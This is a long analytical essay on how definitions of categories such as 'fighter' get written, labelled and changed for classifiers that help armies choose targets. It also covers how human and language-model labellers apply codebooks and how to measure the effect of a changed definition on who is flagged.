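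Surveillance law offers a better model for such emergencies. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a warrant normally needs the approval of both a minister and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge. In an urgent case the minister can issue the warrant alone and the agency can use it immediately, but a commissioner must review it within three working days, and it lapses if the commissioner refuses. An army could handle an urgent change of definition in a similar way. But because a later refusal can't undo a strike, the temporary power should be narrower than the one the unit has asked for, perhaps covering only the people whose combat role is clearest until the second approver has replied.

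## Writing the definition and turning it into labels

A definition owner needs a written definition to approve. The phrase "member of an armed group's fighting forces" is too short, because two careful labellers could disagree about whether it includes a cook. Halterman and Keith sort definitions by how much they specify. Some consist only of the category's name, as in "Is this a protest?", and others give a general meaning, as a dictionary does. A stipulative definition, which an expert writes for one specific use, also states what to include and what to leave out. Halterman and Keith argue that most social science needs stipulative definitions. The need is even greater for a classifier that helps an army choose targets.

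A definition is easier to debate, and can be changed more precisely, when it is divided into separate parts. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022), for example, builds a definition of hate speech for each task from separate criteria.

### A draft entry for fighters

The invented codebook entry below mostly follows the Red Cross test.

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | The labels select files for an analyst to examine in full before anyone decides on an attack. Nobody may use them to justify detention or to count the group's supporters. |
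| 2. Required elements | Label a person "member" only if (a) the person has a lasting role in an organised armed group that is a party to the conflict, and (b) in that role the person commands, carries out or prepares specific attacks, or the group has equipped the person to fight and expects them to do so. |
| 3. Exclusions | The following work does not satisfy 2(b) unless it forms part of a specific attack: cooking, driving, repairs, medical or rescue work, fundraising, recruitment, propaganda, government, ordinary policing, and making, buying or storing weapons. |
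| 4. Time limits | Membership ends when the person leaves the role for good, with or without an announcement. Evidence more than six months old cannot support the label "member" unless newer evidence confirms it. |
| 5. Evidence | Two independent sources must describe what the person does for the group. A classifier's score, a family tie, a shared phone or address, and a stay in the group's buildings do not count as evidence. |
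| 6. Boundary cases | Labellers follow the list of decided cases unless the facts differ. |
| 7. "Indeterminate" | Use this label if there is evidence of a fighting role but it is too thin, too old or contradictory, or if the entry does not cover the case. Record which. Label everyone else "not a member". |
| 8. Treatment of indeterminate cases | Treat the person as a civilian. Keep the file out of the training data but in the test data, and report such files separately. Send any gap in the entry to the definition owner. |

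The list of decided cases that clause 6 refers to might begin like this:

| Person | Label | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb maker with no particular attack in view | Not a member | 3 |
| Driver who regularly takes ammunition to firing positions | Member | 2(b), because the driving forms part of specific attacks |
| Unarmed cook | Not a member | 3 |
| Cook whom the group has armed and expects to fight | Member | 2(b) |
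| Villager who acted as a lookout at one ambush | Not a member | 2(a) |
| Police officer in a force that also gives warning of attacks, whose own duties are unknown | Indeterminate | 5 |
| Fighter last seen with his unit eight months ago | Indeterminate | 4 |
| Man who carries a phone that once belonged to a fighter | Not a member | 5 |

An owner who preferred the American test would replace 2(b) with something like "does a job that a soldier would normally do for a state" and would have to delete much of clause 3. The bomb maker would then count as a member, and the unarmed cook probably would too, though the category's name would stay the same.

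The villager may still have lost protection from attack during the ambush, under the rule on direct participation in hostilities. Direct participation is a different category from membership and needs its own entry, because a label of "member" would still apply after the villager went home.

Some of the clauses guard against mistakes from earlier disputes. American officials cited detention rulings to support targeting rules, and clause 1 forbids that kind of reuse. Clause 3 names rescue work because Lavender's training data reportedly labelled civil defence workers as operatives. Clause 5 rules out a classifier's own score as evidence, because otherwise one model's mistakes could become the next model's training labels. The six-month figure in clause 4 is arbitrary, and a real owner would want to know how quickly people leave the group.

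No codebook can settle every case in advance. Halterman and Keith offer two tests of whether one is complete enough: it should cover every point that experts in the field consider relevant, and two experts working separately with only the codebook should agree almost every time. Even established codebooks have gaps. Of the four protest codebooks that Halterman and Keith compared, two do not mention hunger strikes and two do not mention civil disobedience.

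Lawyers will not agree on who counts as a fighter, but they could still agree on which questions an entry has to answer. Any list of those questions would include whether a bomb maker, a cook, a police officer or a former member counts. The second test is easier to pass by accident, because two analysts from the same office may share an unwritten habit, so at least one of the experts should come from elsewhere.

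### Cases that the entry cannot settle

Labellers can mark doubtful cases "indeterminate" instead of guessing. Under clause 7, they also give the reason, because missing facts require more intelligence, while a gap in the entry requires a decision by its owner.

The rule for indeterminate cases can change a classifier's reported precision considerably. For example, a test set of 1,000 files might contain 200 members, 650 non-members and 150 indeterminate cases. A classifier might flag 240 files, of which 180 are members, 20 are non-members and 40 are indeterminate.

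| Treatment of indeterminate cases | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the test | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Count them as non-members | 180 of 240 | 75% |
| Count them as members | 220 of 240 | 92% |

A developer who drops the doubtful files because they have no clear answer can therefore report 90% in good faith. But when the army uses the classifier, it will score doubtful people like everyone else, and leaving such files out of the training data doesn't teach it to abstain. For this reason, clause 8 keeps doubtful files in the test data, and the analyst who reviews a flagged file also needs the "indeterminate" option.

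### Choosing a proxy

Clause 5 requires a description of what each person does, which armies often lack. Developers who need thousands of labels will look for a recorded fact to use instead, such as a name on a payroll. Which fact they choose can matter more than how well the classifier predicts it.

The best-known example is a commercial model that used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined it using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The model took a year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, and predicted the next year's medical costs. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically for a programme of extra care.

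The model predicted cost almost equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the score that qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, so even an accurate forecast of cost would understate their need. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

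They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
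| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was reasonably good at identifying the patients the others were trained to find, so ordinary performance figures gave little indication that the choice of label would nearly double the share of Black patients. A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, since it includes only diagnosed conditions, but Obermeyer and colleagues found the same racial gap in laboratory results such as blood sugar.

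Doctors corrected only a little of the bias when they reviewed the scores alongside other information before enrolling patients. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Changing only the label reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

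An army that uses a payroll to identify fighters could go wrong in the same way. If an armed group also governs, its payroll includes teachers and clerks, and a classifier could predict who is on it very accurately while finding few fighters. Before approving such a proxy, the owner should ask for a sample of people whose work analysts have established from other evidence, and check how many of those on the payroll have a fighting role.

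### One rule or many opinions

People applying the same definition will sometimes disagree. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that whoever commissions the labels should decide in advance what disagreement means. Prescriptive labelling asks everyone to apply one written rule, so disagreement means that someone has misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. Descriptive labelling asks people for their own view and treats disagreement as information about how opinions differ. A social media company enforcing its policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Many datasets follow neither method consistently, so their labels represent neither a range of opinion nor any single rule.

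To test the difference, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
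| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Judging from the figures, chance alone would have produced roughly 70% agreement, so the first two groups did little better. The people with the short definition also disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their opinion, which suggests they fell back on their own views. An owner who approves a one-sentence definition and sends it to the labellers may therefore be leaving most of the decision to them.

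The experiment was small and covered only one topic. Agreement also doesn't make a rule right. If detailed guidelines counted cooks as fighters, twenty labellers using them would presumably agree about cooks. But the guidelines do give outsiders a text they can read and challenge. Röttger and colleagues stress this advantage, though they accept that detailed rules never remove personal judgement entirely. *Hate Speech Criteria* makes the same point about criminal law, where even experts can reach different verdicts.

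A fighter classifier should have prescriptive labels, since an army should by law apply a consistent rule. Opinions can still help at the drafting stage, when the owner can ask lawyers, analysts and people who have lived under the armed group to sort some files without a codebook. The files they disagree on are good candidates for the list of boundary cases.

### Recording facts or judging violations

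Even with a clear rule, the wording of the question affects the label. Codebook writers can ask labellers to record facts ("Is the dog large?") and have a computer apply the rule, or they can show labellers the rule and ask whether the case breaks it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the two methods often produce different labels, though logically they should match.

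Researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 images or pieces of text for each code, and 20 people labelled each item under each of two methods. One group of labellers was shown only the list of three features and said whether each was present in the item. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a labeller marked any of them. The other group read the code and judged whether the item broke it.

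The people who recorded facts produced more violations under all four codes. The share of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation was on average 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The two methods gave significantly different results for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. The figure was 63% for meals on which the people recording facts had disagreed.

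The "any of three" rule could explain some of the gap. If labellers wrongly mark each feature 5% of the time, independently, about 14% of harmless items will count as violations. But people who judged violations also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often than the fact recorders did. Telling the fact recorders about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not close the gap, and neither the order of the questions nor a switch from "violation" to "compliance" made a significant difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that labellers give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation, since a wrong accusation is more likely to harm someone than a wrong description.

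Models trained on the two sets of labels differed in the same way. Those trained on recorded facts were harsher, more often reporting a violation where people who had read the rule saw none. Their loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. The accuracy comparison favours the models trained on judgements, because the researchers tested every model against judgements, but this doesn't affect the finding that the other models were harsher.

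Röttger's experiment doesn't cover this problem because, as Balagopalan and colleagues point out, labellers in both of its main methods describe a post rather than decide whether it breaks a rule.

The difference matters for tests that rely on a list of signs, such as the American test for membership of an armed group. Someone who ticks "stayed at a guesthouse" or "travelled with members" may never consider whether the person is a fighter. If a computer treats any tick as enough, the category will probably be wider than if the same labellers had judged each case against the full entry. The experiment doesn't show which labels are right, and its participants were online workers judging invented codes under no pressure. An intelligence officer whose superiors want more targets might count doubtful cases as members. The safest course is to ask the labeller to record the facts and then judge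 the case against the whole entry, and to send files where the two conflict to a second reader.

### Who decides what the labellers write

Labellers can exercise judgement only if they know what their labels are for, and commercial labellers often do not. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and interviewed 24 labellers, managers and engineers for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. They found that clients largely decided the categories and that the companies passed them to the workers, who mostly accepted them as given.

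In one project, the Sofia company marked damage on photographs of cars for a Spanish client. The client supplied step-by-step instructions and its own software, in which workers picked the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage, and classified its type and severity. Ali, who briefed the team and checked its work, did not know why the client wanted the labels and had not asked. The company's founder had only a vague idea that they were for an insurance app. When workers labelled similar damage differently, Ali called them into the office to get them to label it the same way, which the founder called "the standardization of everyone's understanding". The client asked the researchers not to publish its categories, which it considered a commercial advantage.

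A project in Buenos Aires was an exception, because a potential client let the workers devise the categories. They had to count the vehicles entering a petrol station on video, and they began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. They soon added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, with approval from a team leader and a quality analyst, and wondered whether an ambulance needed its own category. Several of them worried about what the client expected. "We are not really used to this kind of ambiguity," said Elisabeth, who reviewed the team's labels.

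Miceli and colleagues conclude that research on biased labels has paid too much attention to the prejudices of individual workers and too little to the people who instruct them. They chose companies with clear hierarchies, so their fieldwork was likely to find instructions coming from above, and vehicles are much less contentious to label than people. Still, their account makes it clear that the place to look for control over labels is with the people who write the instructions and those who accept or reject the finished work.

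Approving the codebook is not enough to give a definition owner control of the category. A project manager who tells workers to "count those as yes" has changed it, perhaps in a chat message that the owner never sees. The contractors in Sofia were paid by the picture, which gives a worker little reason to stop and question a category. An "indeterminate" label will work only if workers can use it without losing income or annoying their supervisor.

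### When a language model does the labelling

Many organisations now give the codebook to a language model instead of human labellers. This removes most of the hierarchy that Miceli and colleagues describe, but Halterman and Keith argued in 2025 that careful definition matters as much as before. In trial rounds, human labellers would ask whether strikes counted as protests, or how many people made a protest, and their questions forced researchers to complete the codebook. A language model will produce a plausible label even for a category that nobody has defined, with no sign of a problem, which Halterman and Keith call "silent failure".

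They cite examples from their field, including a 2021 study they wrote with two colleagues. It asked a model whether police in India had failed to act or intervene during communal violence, but didn't define intervention. They also cite a well-known comparison of language models across 25 social science tasks, which mostly left category definitions out of its prompts.

Skipping the definition saves little time. In an illustration by Halterman and Keith, a researcher spends two weeks writing the codebook, one day labelling a sample by hand and $10 on a model that labels the rest. The traditional route would take the same researcher about two years, half of it spent getting a grant. Writing the codebook is most of the work when using the model, and a more accurate model cannot replace it.

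A longer codebook has a drawback, however, because language models apply long instructions less reliably. Halterman and Keith therefore see a trade-off between leaving a question open and adding so much text that the model misses the answer. They also think a model could help find difficult cases while a codebook is still in draft, but warn that researchers might become overconfident that they had found them all.

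### Changing the text without changing the classifier

A good definition has no effect if the model ignores it. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) audited how often that happens by using mismatched definitions, as Halterman and Keith had done earlier. They took codebooks for three sets of political texts and attached every definition to a different category's name. If the definition of a march appeared under "rally", for example, a model that followed the codebook would label a march a "rally".

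Their main model was Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They tested it on 1,000 texts from each set, with ten rearrangements of the definitions.

| Texts | Followed the supplied definition | Kept the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports of US protests | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 66% |
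| Sentences from party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 67% |

In all three sets, the model kept the original label more often than it followed the definition. But in two of them, most of its answers matched neither, so confusion explains more of the result than a tendency to keep the original labels.

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and a Llama model of similar size on each set of texts, which means they trained the existing models further on labelled examples, and then repeated the audit. All six fine-tuned models kept the original labels more often than before, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Only one became reliably better at following the supplied definitions, by 2 points. All six also scored higher on the ordinary test with the original codebook. Someone who looked only at that score would have concluded that the models had learned the codebook better, when they had mainly learned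 to reproduce the old labels.

Many systems also look up labelled examples that resemble the case being classified and add them to the prompt. Mishra and colleagues found that these examples had a strong influence. On the Pakistani reports, they swapped two common labels, "assassination" and "terrorism", on the stored examples but left the definitions unchanged. Mistral-7B's score against the original labels fell from 0.77 to 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both false positives and missed cases lower the score. In another test, they gave every definition a new label but kept the old labels on the examples, and the model scored only about 0.02 against the new codebook. After they relabelled the examples to match, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70.

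An owner who narrows the written definition may therefore change very little. If an army deleted police officers from its definition of a fighter but kept old stored examples that labelled them as members, a system of this kind could keep flagging them. More worryingly, someone can widen the category by relabelling the stored examples, and the written definition will still be exactly as the owner approved it. The written definition has no direct effect on a classifier that learns only from labels, like the housing office's complaints filter.

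The percentages are a much less certain guide to current language models. Mistral-7B is small and old, and all the texts were in English. The largest model in the audit, with 70 billion parameters, followed the supplied definition for 24.5% of the protest reports, 24.5% of the Pakistani reports and none of the manifesto sentences. That check covered only 200 texts from each set and a single rearrangement, and today's leading models are far more capable. Mamaev and colleagues tested newer models and found that swapping one definition for another did change the models' labels.

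In the audit, Mishra and colleagues swapped the names of categories without changing their contents, but real disputes usually change what a category includes while keeping its name. A model that won't label a march a "rally" might still follow a rule that "member" no longer includes cooks, because that rule doesn't contradict the word's ordinary meaning. It might also miss the exclusion, which is easy to overlook in a long codebook.

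## Measuring what a changed definition does

Before the owner of a definition approves new wording, somebody should find out how many people it would move into or out of the category. The system's performance figures can't measure this, because they depend on the definition the testers apply.

### One list, two precision figures

The numbers in this example are invented. An army watches a territory of 1,000,000 people. Under a narrow definition, close to the Red Cross test, 20,000 of them are fighters. A wide definition adds 15,000 support workers, such as cooks, drivers and clerks, for a total of 35,000 members. The other 965,000 people fall outside both definitions. The army's system flags 30,000 people, of whom 16,000 are fighters, 11,000 are support workers and 3,000 are neither.

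| Definition used to check the list | Members in the population | Correctly flagged | Precision | Share of members missed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 35,000 | 27,000 of 30,000 | 90% | 23% | 98.9% |
| Narrow | 20,000 | 16,000 of 30,000 | 53% | 20% | 98.2% |

The system and the list are the same in both rows, but the definition is different. An officer who reports 90% precision and a critic who objects that nearly half the people on the list are not fighters can therefore both be right. Lavender's reported 90% is hard to interpret for the same reason.

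The problem is hard to see in the last two columns. Overall accuracy barely changes, as is usual with a rare category, and the share of members missed is slightly lower under the narrow definition.

A real army would not know exactly who was on its list, but it could estimate this by labelling the same cases under both definitions, known as dual coding. With a random sample of 400 names from the list, the estimates would usually fall within about three and five percentage points of the true figures of 90% and 53%, respectively. Estimating how many fighters the system misses is much harder, because only 4,000 of the 970,000 people it did not flag are fighters. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged people would contain about four fighters.

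### Separating the definition from the threshold

Suppose the list held 10,000 names a month earlier. Since then, the army has retrained the system on labels that follow the wide definition and has also lowered the threshold. To find out how much each change lengthened the list, the data team can run both the old and new versions of the system at both the old and new thresholds.

| People flagged | Old threshold | Lower threshold |
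|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Wide definition | 19,000 | 30,000 |

The list grew by 20,000 names. If the team changes the definition before the threshold, it will attribute 9,000 names to the definition and 11,000 to the threshold. If it changes the threshold first, it will attribute 16,000 to the definition and 4,000 to the threshold. Both calculations are correct, so an official who wants to play down the new definition can choose the one that changes the definition first.

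Economists often run into this problem, as Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) note in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*. Banks do too, when they need to explain why this year's forecast of loan losses differs from last year's. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe a standard remedy, which is to average each change's contribution over every possible order. The result is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. If F stands for the number of people flagged, then:

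definition's contribution = ½ × [F(wide, old) − F(narrow, old)] + ½ × [F(wide, lower) − F(narrow, lower)]

This gives half of 9,000 plus half of 16,000, or 12,500 names. The same calculation attributes 7,500 names to the threshold, and the two add up to 20,000.

Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, argues for reporting the joint effect separately. In the example, changing the definition alone adds 9,000 names and changing the threshold alone adds 4,000. The other 7,000 appear only when the army makes both changes. Naszodi compares a joint effect to the pleasure of drinking instant coffee, which it makes no sense to credit to the powder or the water alone because the coffee needs both. The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. Naszodi studied why the share of couples with the same level of education changed over time. For Romania between 1977 and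 1992, the estimated effect of people's preferences changed from negative to positive when it included the joint effect.

An owner considering undoing a change needs all four counts. Restoring the narrow definition while keeping the lower threshold would remove 16,000 names, more than the average of 12,500. Restoring only the old threshold would remove 11,000. A supporter of the wide definition could also fairly point out that it finds more fighters, since its list of 30,000 names includes 16,000 of them and the narrow definition's list at the same threshold has only 14,000 names in total.

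Each additional change doubles the number of runs, so a team that has also relabelled the system's stored examples needs eight. Mei and Lin warn that the method works only if every combination can run and makes sense, and they advise treating changes that depend on each other as one. A new definition and the stored examples depend on each other because a model may keep following the examples' old labels, as Mishra and colleagues found. A team that tested the definition without relabelling the examples could therefore badly underestimate the effect of the finished change.

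### Finding the old threshold after retraining

Using an old threshold with a new definition also needs care, because retraining changes a model's scores. A model trained on a larger category may well give higher scores in general, so a score of 0.7 would no longer mean the same thing.

*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) shows how much the scales of separately trained models can differ. It pooled forecasts from five models, each trained for a different period. On the shortest forecasts, a case followed by the event outscored a case not followed by it just 54% of the time, little better than chance. Replacing each score with its percentile on a validation set (cases kept aside for checking) raised the figure to 88%. The order of cases within each model stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from putting the five models on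 a common scale.

A fair comparison of two models has to hold constant a measure that means the same thing for both. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, uses the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases a model flags. Berlin works on AI security at Cisco, where teams constantly retrain their detectors to keep up with new attacks. Each new model gets its own table for converting scores, so that a threshold of 0.5 on the converted scores always flags one harmless case in 1,000. In a test on credit card payments, with target rates between 10% and 0.1%, the rates on fresh data stayed within 2.3% of their targets.

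Changing the definition also changes who counts as a false positive, a problem that Berlin's detectors do not have. The 15,000 support workers are non-members under the narrow definition and members under the wide one. If the army matched false positive rates using each definition's own non-members, it would be comparing rates for two different groups. It should use only the 965,000 people who fall outside both definitions. If the old model flagged 500 of them at the old threshold, the equivalent threshold for the retrained model is the score at which it also flags 500. The four counts in the example assume that the data team chose the threshold this way.

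Few armies could do this precisely. Berlin gives a rule for how many harmless cases a team needs:

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

Here p is the target false positive rate and r is the acceptable error as a share of that rate. For a rate of 500 in 965,000 and an error of 25%, the army would need about 124,000 people it confidently knew were outside both definitions. The method also assumes that harmless cases behave much the same from one month to the next, but their behavior changes in a war that drives people from their homes and makes them change phones.

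The team could instead keep the list the same length. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which deals with language models that grade other systems' answers, recommends testing the old and new versions on the same set of items before reusing a cut-off. One of its comparisons takes the new version's top 30% under a fixed budget. The army could similarly compare the 10,000 people whom each model scores highest. This suits a unit with only enough analysts to examine 10,000 files. But changing the definition can then affect only who is on the list, not how long it is, so somebody has to compare the names.

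### Definition sensitivity and the paraphrase floor

A language model that simply answers yes or no has no threshold to adjust. A team can give it the same cases twice, with a different definition each time, and count how many labels change. Mamaev and colleagues call the result definition sensitivity. For two definitions it is:

definition sensitivity = cases that get different labels under the two definitions / cases labelled under both

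With more than two definitions, they calculate this share for every pair and take the average.

Some labels would change even if two definitions meant the same thing, because a language model's output depends on wording. Mamaev and colleagues measure this with paraphrases, which reword a definition but keep its rules. The paraphrase floor is the average share of labels that differ between two wordings of one definition. If definition sensitivity is well above the floor, the rules themselves probably affected the labels. If the two are close, the model may be relying on a meaning of the concept it learned before it was given the definition.

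The result also depends on which cases go into the calculation. In the army example, replacing the narrow definition with the wide one changes the correct label of 15,000 people, or 1.5% of the population. But it changes the label of 11,000 of the 30,000 people on the list, or 37%. An official could truthfully say that the new definition affects 1.5% of cases, even though it would allow the army to target 75% more people. For a rare category, the number of people added should always accompany the percentage.

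### Six concepts under competing definitions

In a November 2026 study, Mamaev and colleagues gave 25 definitions of six concepts, taken from published codebooks and research, to three language models: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The models labelled 3,249 texts about possible protests, a separate set of news articles for both assassination and terrorism, and 600 texts for each of the other concepts. They could answer "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate". The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result among the three models.

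| Concept | Definition sensitivity | Paraphrase floor | Sensitivity divided by floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% | 3.9–7.0 |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% | 2.7–4.6 |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% | 2.0–3.0 |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% | 2.0–2.2 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% | 1.8–2.6 |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% | 1.8–2.9 |

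Definition sensitivity was above the floor for every concept and every model. It ranged from 2.9% to 61.0%, against floors of 1.4% to 22.2%. Few labels could change for hate speech because no model counted more than 3.3% of those texts as hate speech under any definition, so its low sensitivity is not evidence that the definitions agree.

#### Assassination and terrorism

The assassination definitions differ, for example, on whether failed attempts count. In one article, militants stabbed a government minister, who survived. All three models labeled this an assassination under the rules of the Global Terrorism Database, an American record of attacks, but not under a version of those rules that requires the target to die. Adding that requirement changed 19.5% to 29.2% of labels, depending on the model. The largest disagreement, 48.1% to 64.2% of labels, was between the database's rules and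 the Red Cross definition of targeted killing. Gemma labeled 22.8% of the articles as assassinations under one definition and 68.0% under another.

Some of these changes were mistakes by the models. Any killing that meets the stricter version of the database's rules must also meet the ordinary version, but the models' labels were consistent with this in only 90.4% to 95.5% of such cases. Mamaev and colleagues also repeated some of Claude's assassination prompts word for word, and 12.2% of its labels changed, about as many as when they reworded the definition.

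Definitions of terrorism differ on whether soldiers can be victims of it. One article described gunmen who shot dead a senior army general outside his home, and a new militant group that claimed responsibility. The models labeled the attack as terrorism under a definition that does not distinguish combatants from others, but not under the terrorism researcher Alex Schmid's definition, in which the main victims are generally civilians. Qwen labeled 27.0% of the articles differently under the two definitions, compared with 52.3% for Claude and 58.1% for Gemma.

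The choice of model also had a large effect on how many articles were counted as terrorism. Claude classified at least 29.0% of the articles as terrorism under every definition, while Gemma and Qwen never classified more than 28.3%. An organisation that replaced Gemma with Claude could therefore widen the category without changing the definition. Protest counts, however, varied more between definitions than between models.

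#### A revised codebook

Most of these comparisons are between different researchers' definitions, but one is between two editions of the same codebook. The Crowd Counting Consortium's 2021 rules for protests included labour strikes and striking workers' pickets, but its 2024 rules leave them out. Halterman and Keith report that the reason was limited resources, so the definition seems to have changed because of workload rather than a new view of what a protest is.

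| Model | Counted as protests, 2021 rules | Counted as protests, 2024 rules | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 68.6% | 61.3% | 9.7% |
| Qwen | 66.1% | 57.6% | 13.0% |
| Claude | 72.0% | 70.3% | 20.3% |

Claude's share of "include" labels fell the least, by 1.7 percentage points, although Claude changed the most labels. It moved 309 texts from "include" to "exclude" and only 14 the other way, which alone would have lowered the share by about nine points. It must therefore also have moved about 240 more texts from "indeterminate" to "include" than it moved back. Some of these changes were probably noise, since rewording a protest definition changed 12.0% of Claude's labels on average. Even so, anyone who compared only the totals would have wrongly concluded that the revision hardly mattered, a mistake that counting the texts moved in each direction avoids.

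#### The fake news figure

The highest figure in the study, 61.0% for Claude on fake news, is the least reliable. The texts were single-sentence claims, but some of the definitions depend on facts about the news outlet, which the claims do not include. Claude received the claims in batches of up to 50 and seems to have applied one label to each batch. Under five of the six prompts, it gave the same label to at least 98.8% of the claims. Two definitions could therefore produce different labels for almost every claim or for none, depending on whether Claude applied "exclude" or "indeterminate". When Mamaev and colleagues reran one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

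They acknowledge that this amounts to 12 observations rather than 600. The 22.2% floor has the same problem, because it comes entirely from four batches. Without Claude's results for fake news, the study's highest sensitivity is 53.7% and its highest floor is 15.2%.

The percentages for protest, assassination and terrorism are probably higher than they would be for ordinary news, because Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included doubtful cases. They also planned to measure disagreement over individual requirements, such as the minimum size of a crowd, but did not report it. That measure would be especially useful to a definition's owner, because it would show which clause to argue about.

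### When every case must be yes or no

Many of the changes in these tests involved the label "indeterminate". Under a definition of protest from the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, Gemma labelled 9.1% of the texts "include" and 63.2% "indeterminate". An organisation that needs a yes-or-no answer for every text could report that 9.1% describe protests, or 72.3%, depending on how it counts the indeterminate ones. The rule for counting indeterminate texts can therefore change the total more than a formal revision of the definition does, since the Crowd Counting Consortium's revision moved the same model's total by only 7.3 points.

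The effect is especially large when the category is rare. If only 1% of the files in the army example were indeterminate, counting all 10,000 of those people as fighters would raise the total under the narrow definition from 20,000 to 30,000.

Requiring people who label cases by hand to choose one answer also loses information. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with letting people select every answer they consider reasonable. In the paper's simulations, the forced choice made a property such as toxicity look less common.

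They also examined a real collection of online comments in which "not toxic" and "hard to say" had been combined into one answer. Nobody can now tell how many of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". If none of them would, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with people on 61% of the comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% of them would, Claude's agreement fell to 42% and Mistral Small's rose to 100%. Mistral Small had probably called nearly every comment toxic, so its score depended heavily on the assumption about missing answers. Both models are old, but a newer model's score on the same labels would have the same uncertainty.

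Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding "maybe" as an answer, much like the "indeterminate" label in the draft codebook. When comparing two definitions, the team should report the indeterminate cases separately under each and apply the same rule to them both times. Otherwise it will mistake the effect of a different rule for an effect of the new definition.

### People with different definitions

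In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (August 2026), Wessel, Spinde and colleagues tested whether human labellers follow the codebook's definition of a concept or fall back on their own idea of it. They asked 354 people in the United States to read six news articles each, from a set of 300, and rate them from 1 to 6 for four kinds of bias. For each kind, Wessel and colleagues wrote definitions of three different concepts that researchers call by the same name. Linguistic bias, for example, could mean loaded words, grammar that hides who did something, or demeaning labels for people. Each definition had a short version with one example and a long version with three.

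Each participant saw only one definition of each kind of bias, chosen at random. Someone who saw two might have compared them and adjusted their answers. That risk is a good reason for an organisation to use separate groups of labellers when it dual-codes its own cases.

The language models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B did the same task. The table gives the largest difference between the average ratings under any two concepts. Agreement is measured among people who rated the same article under the same definition, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

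| Kind of bias | Largest difference, people | Largest difference, models | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 0.84 | 1.08–1.47 | 0.17 |
| Gender | 0.34 | 0.06–0.96 | 0.11 |
| Political | 0.19 | 0.37–0.76 | 0.56 |
| Context (missing facts, unequal treatment of sources or needless emotional detail) | 0.21 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.18 |

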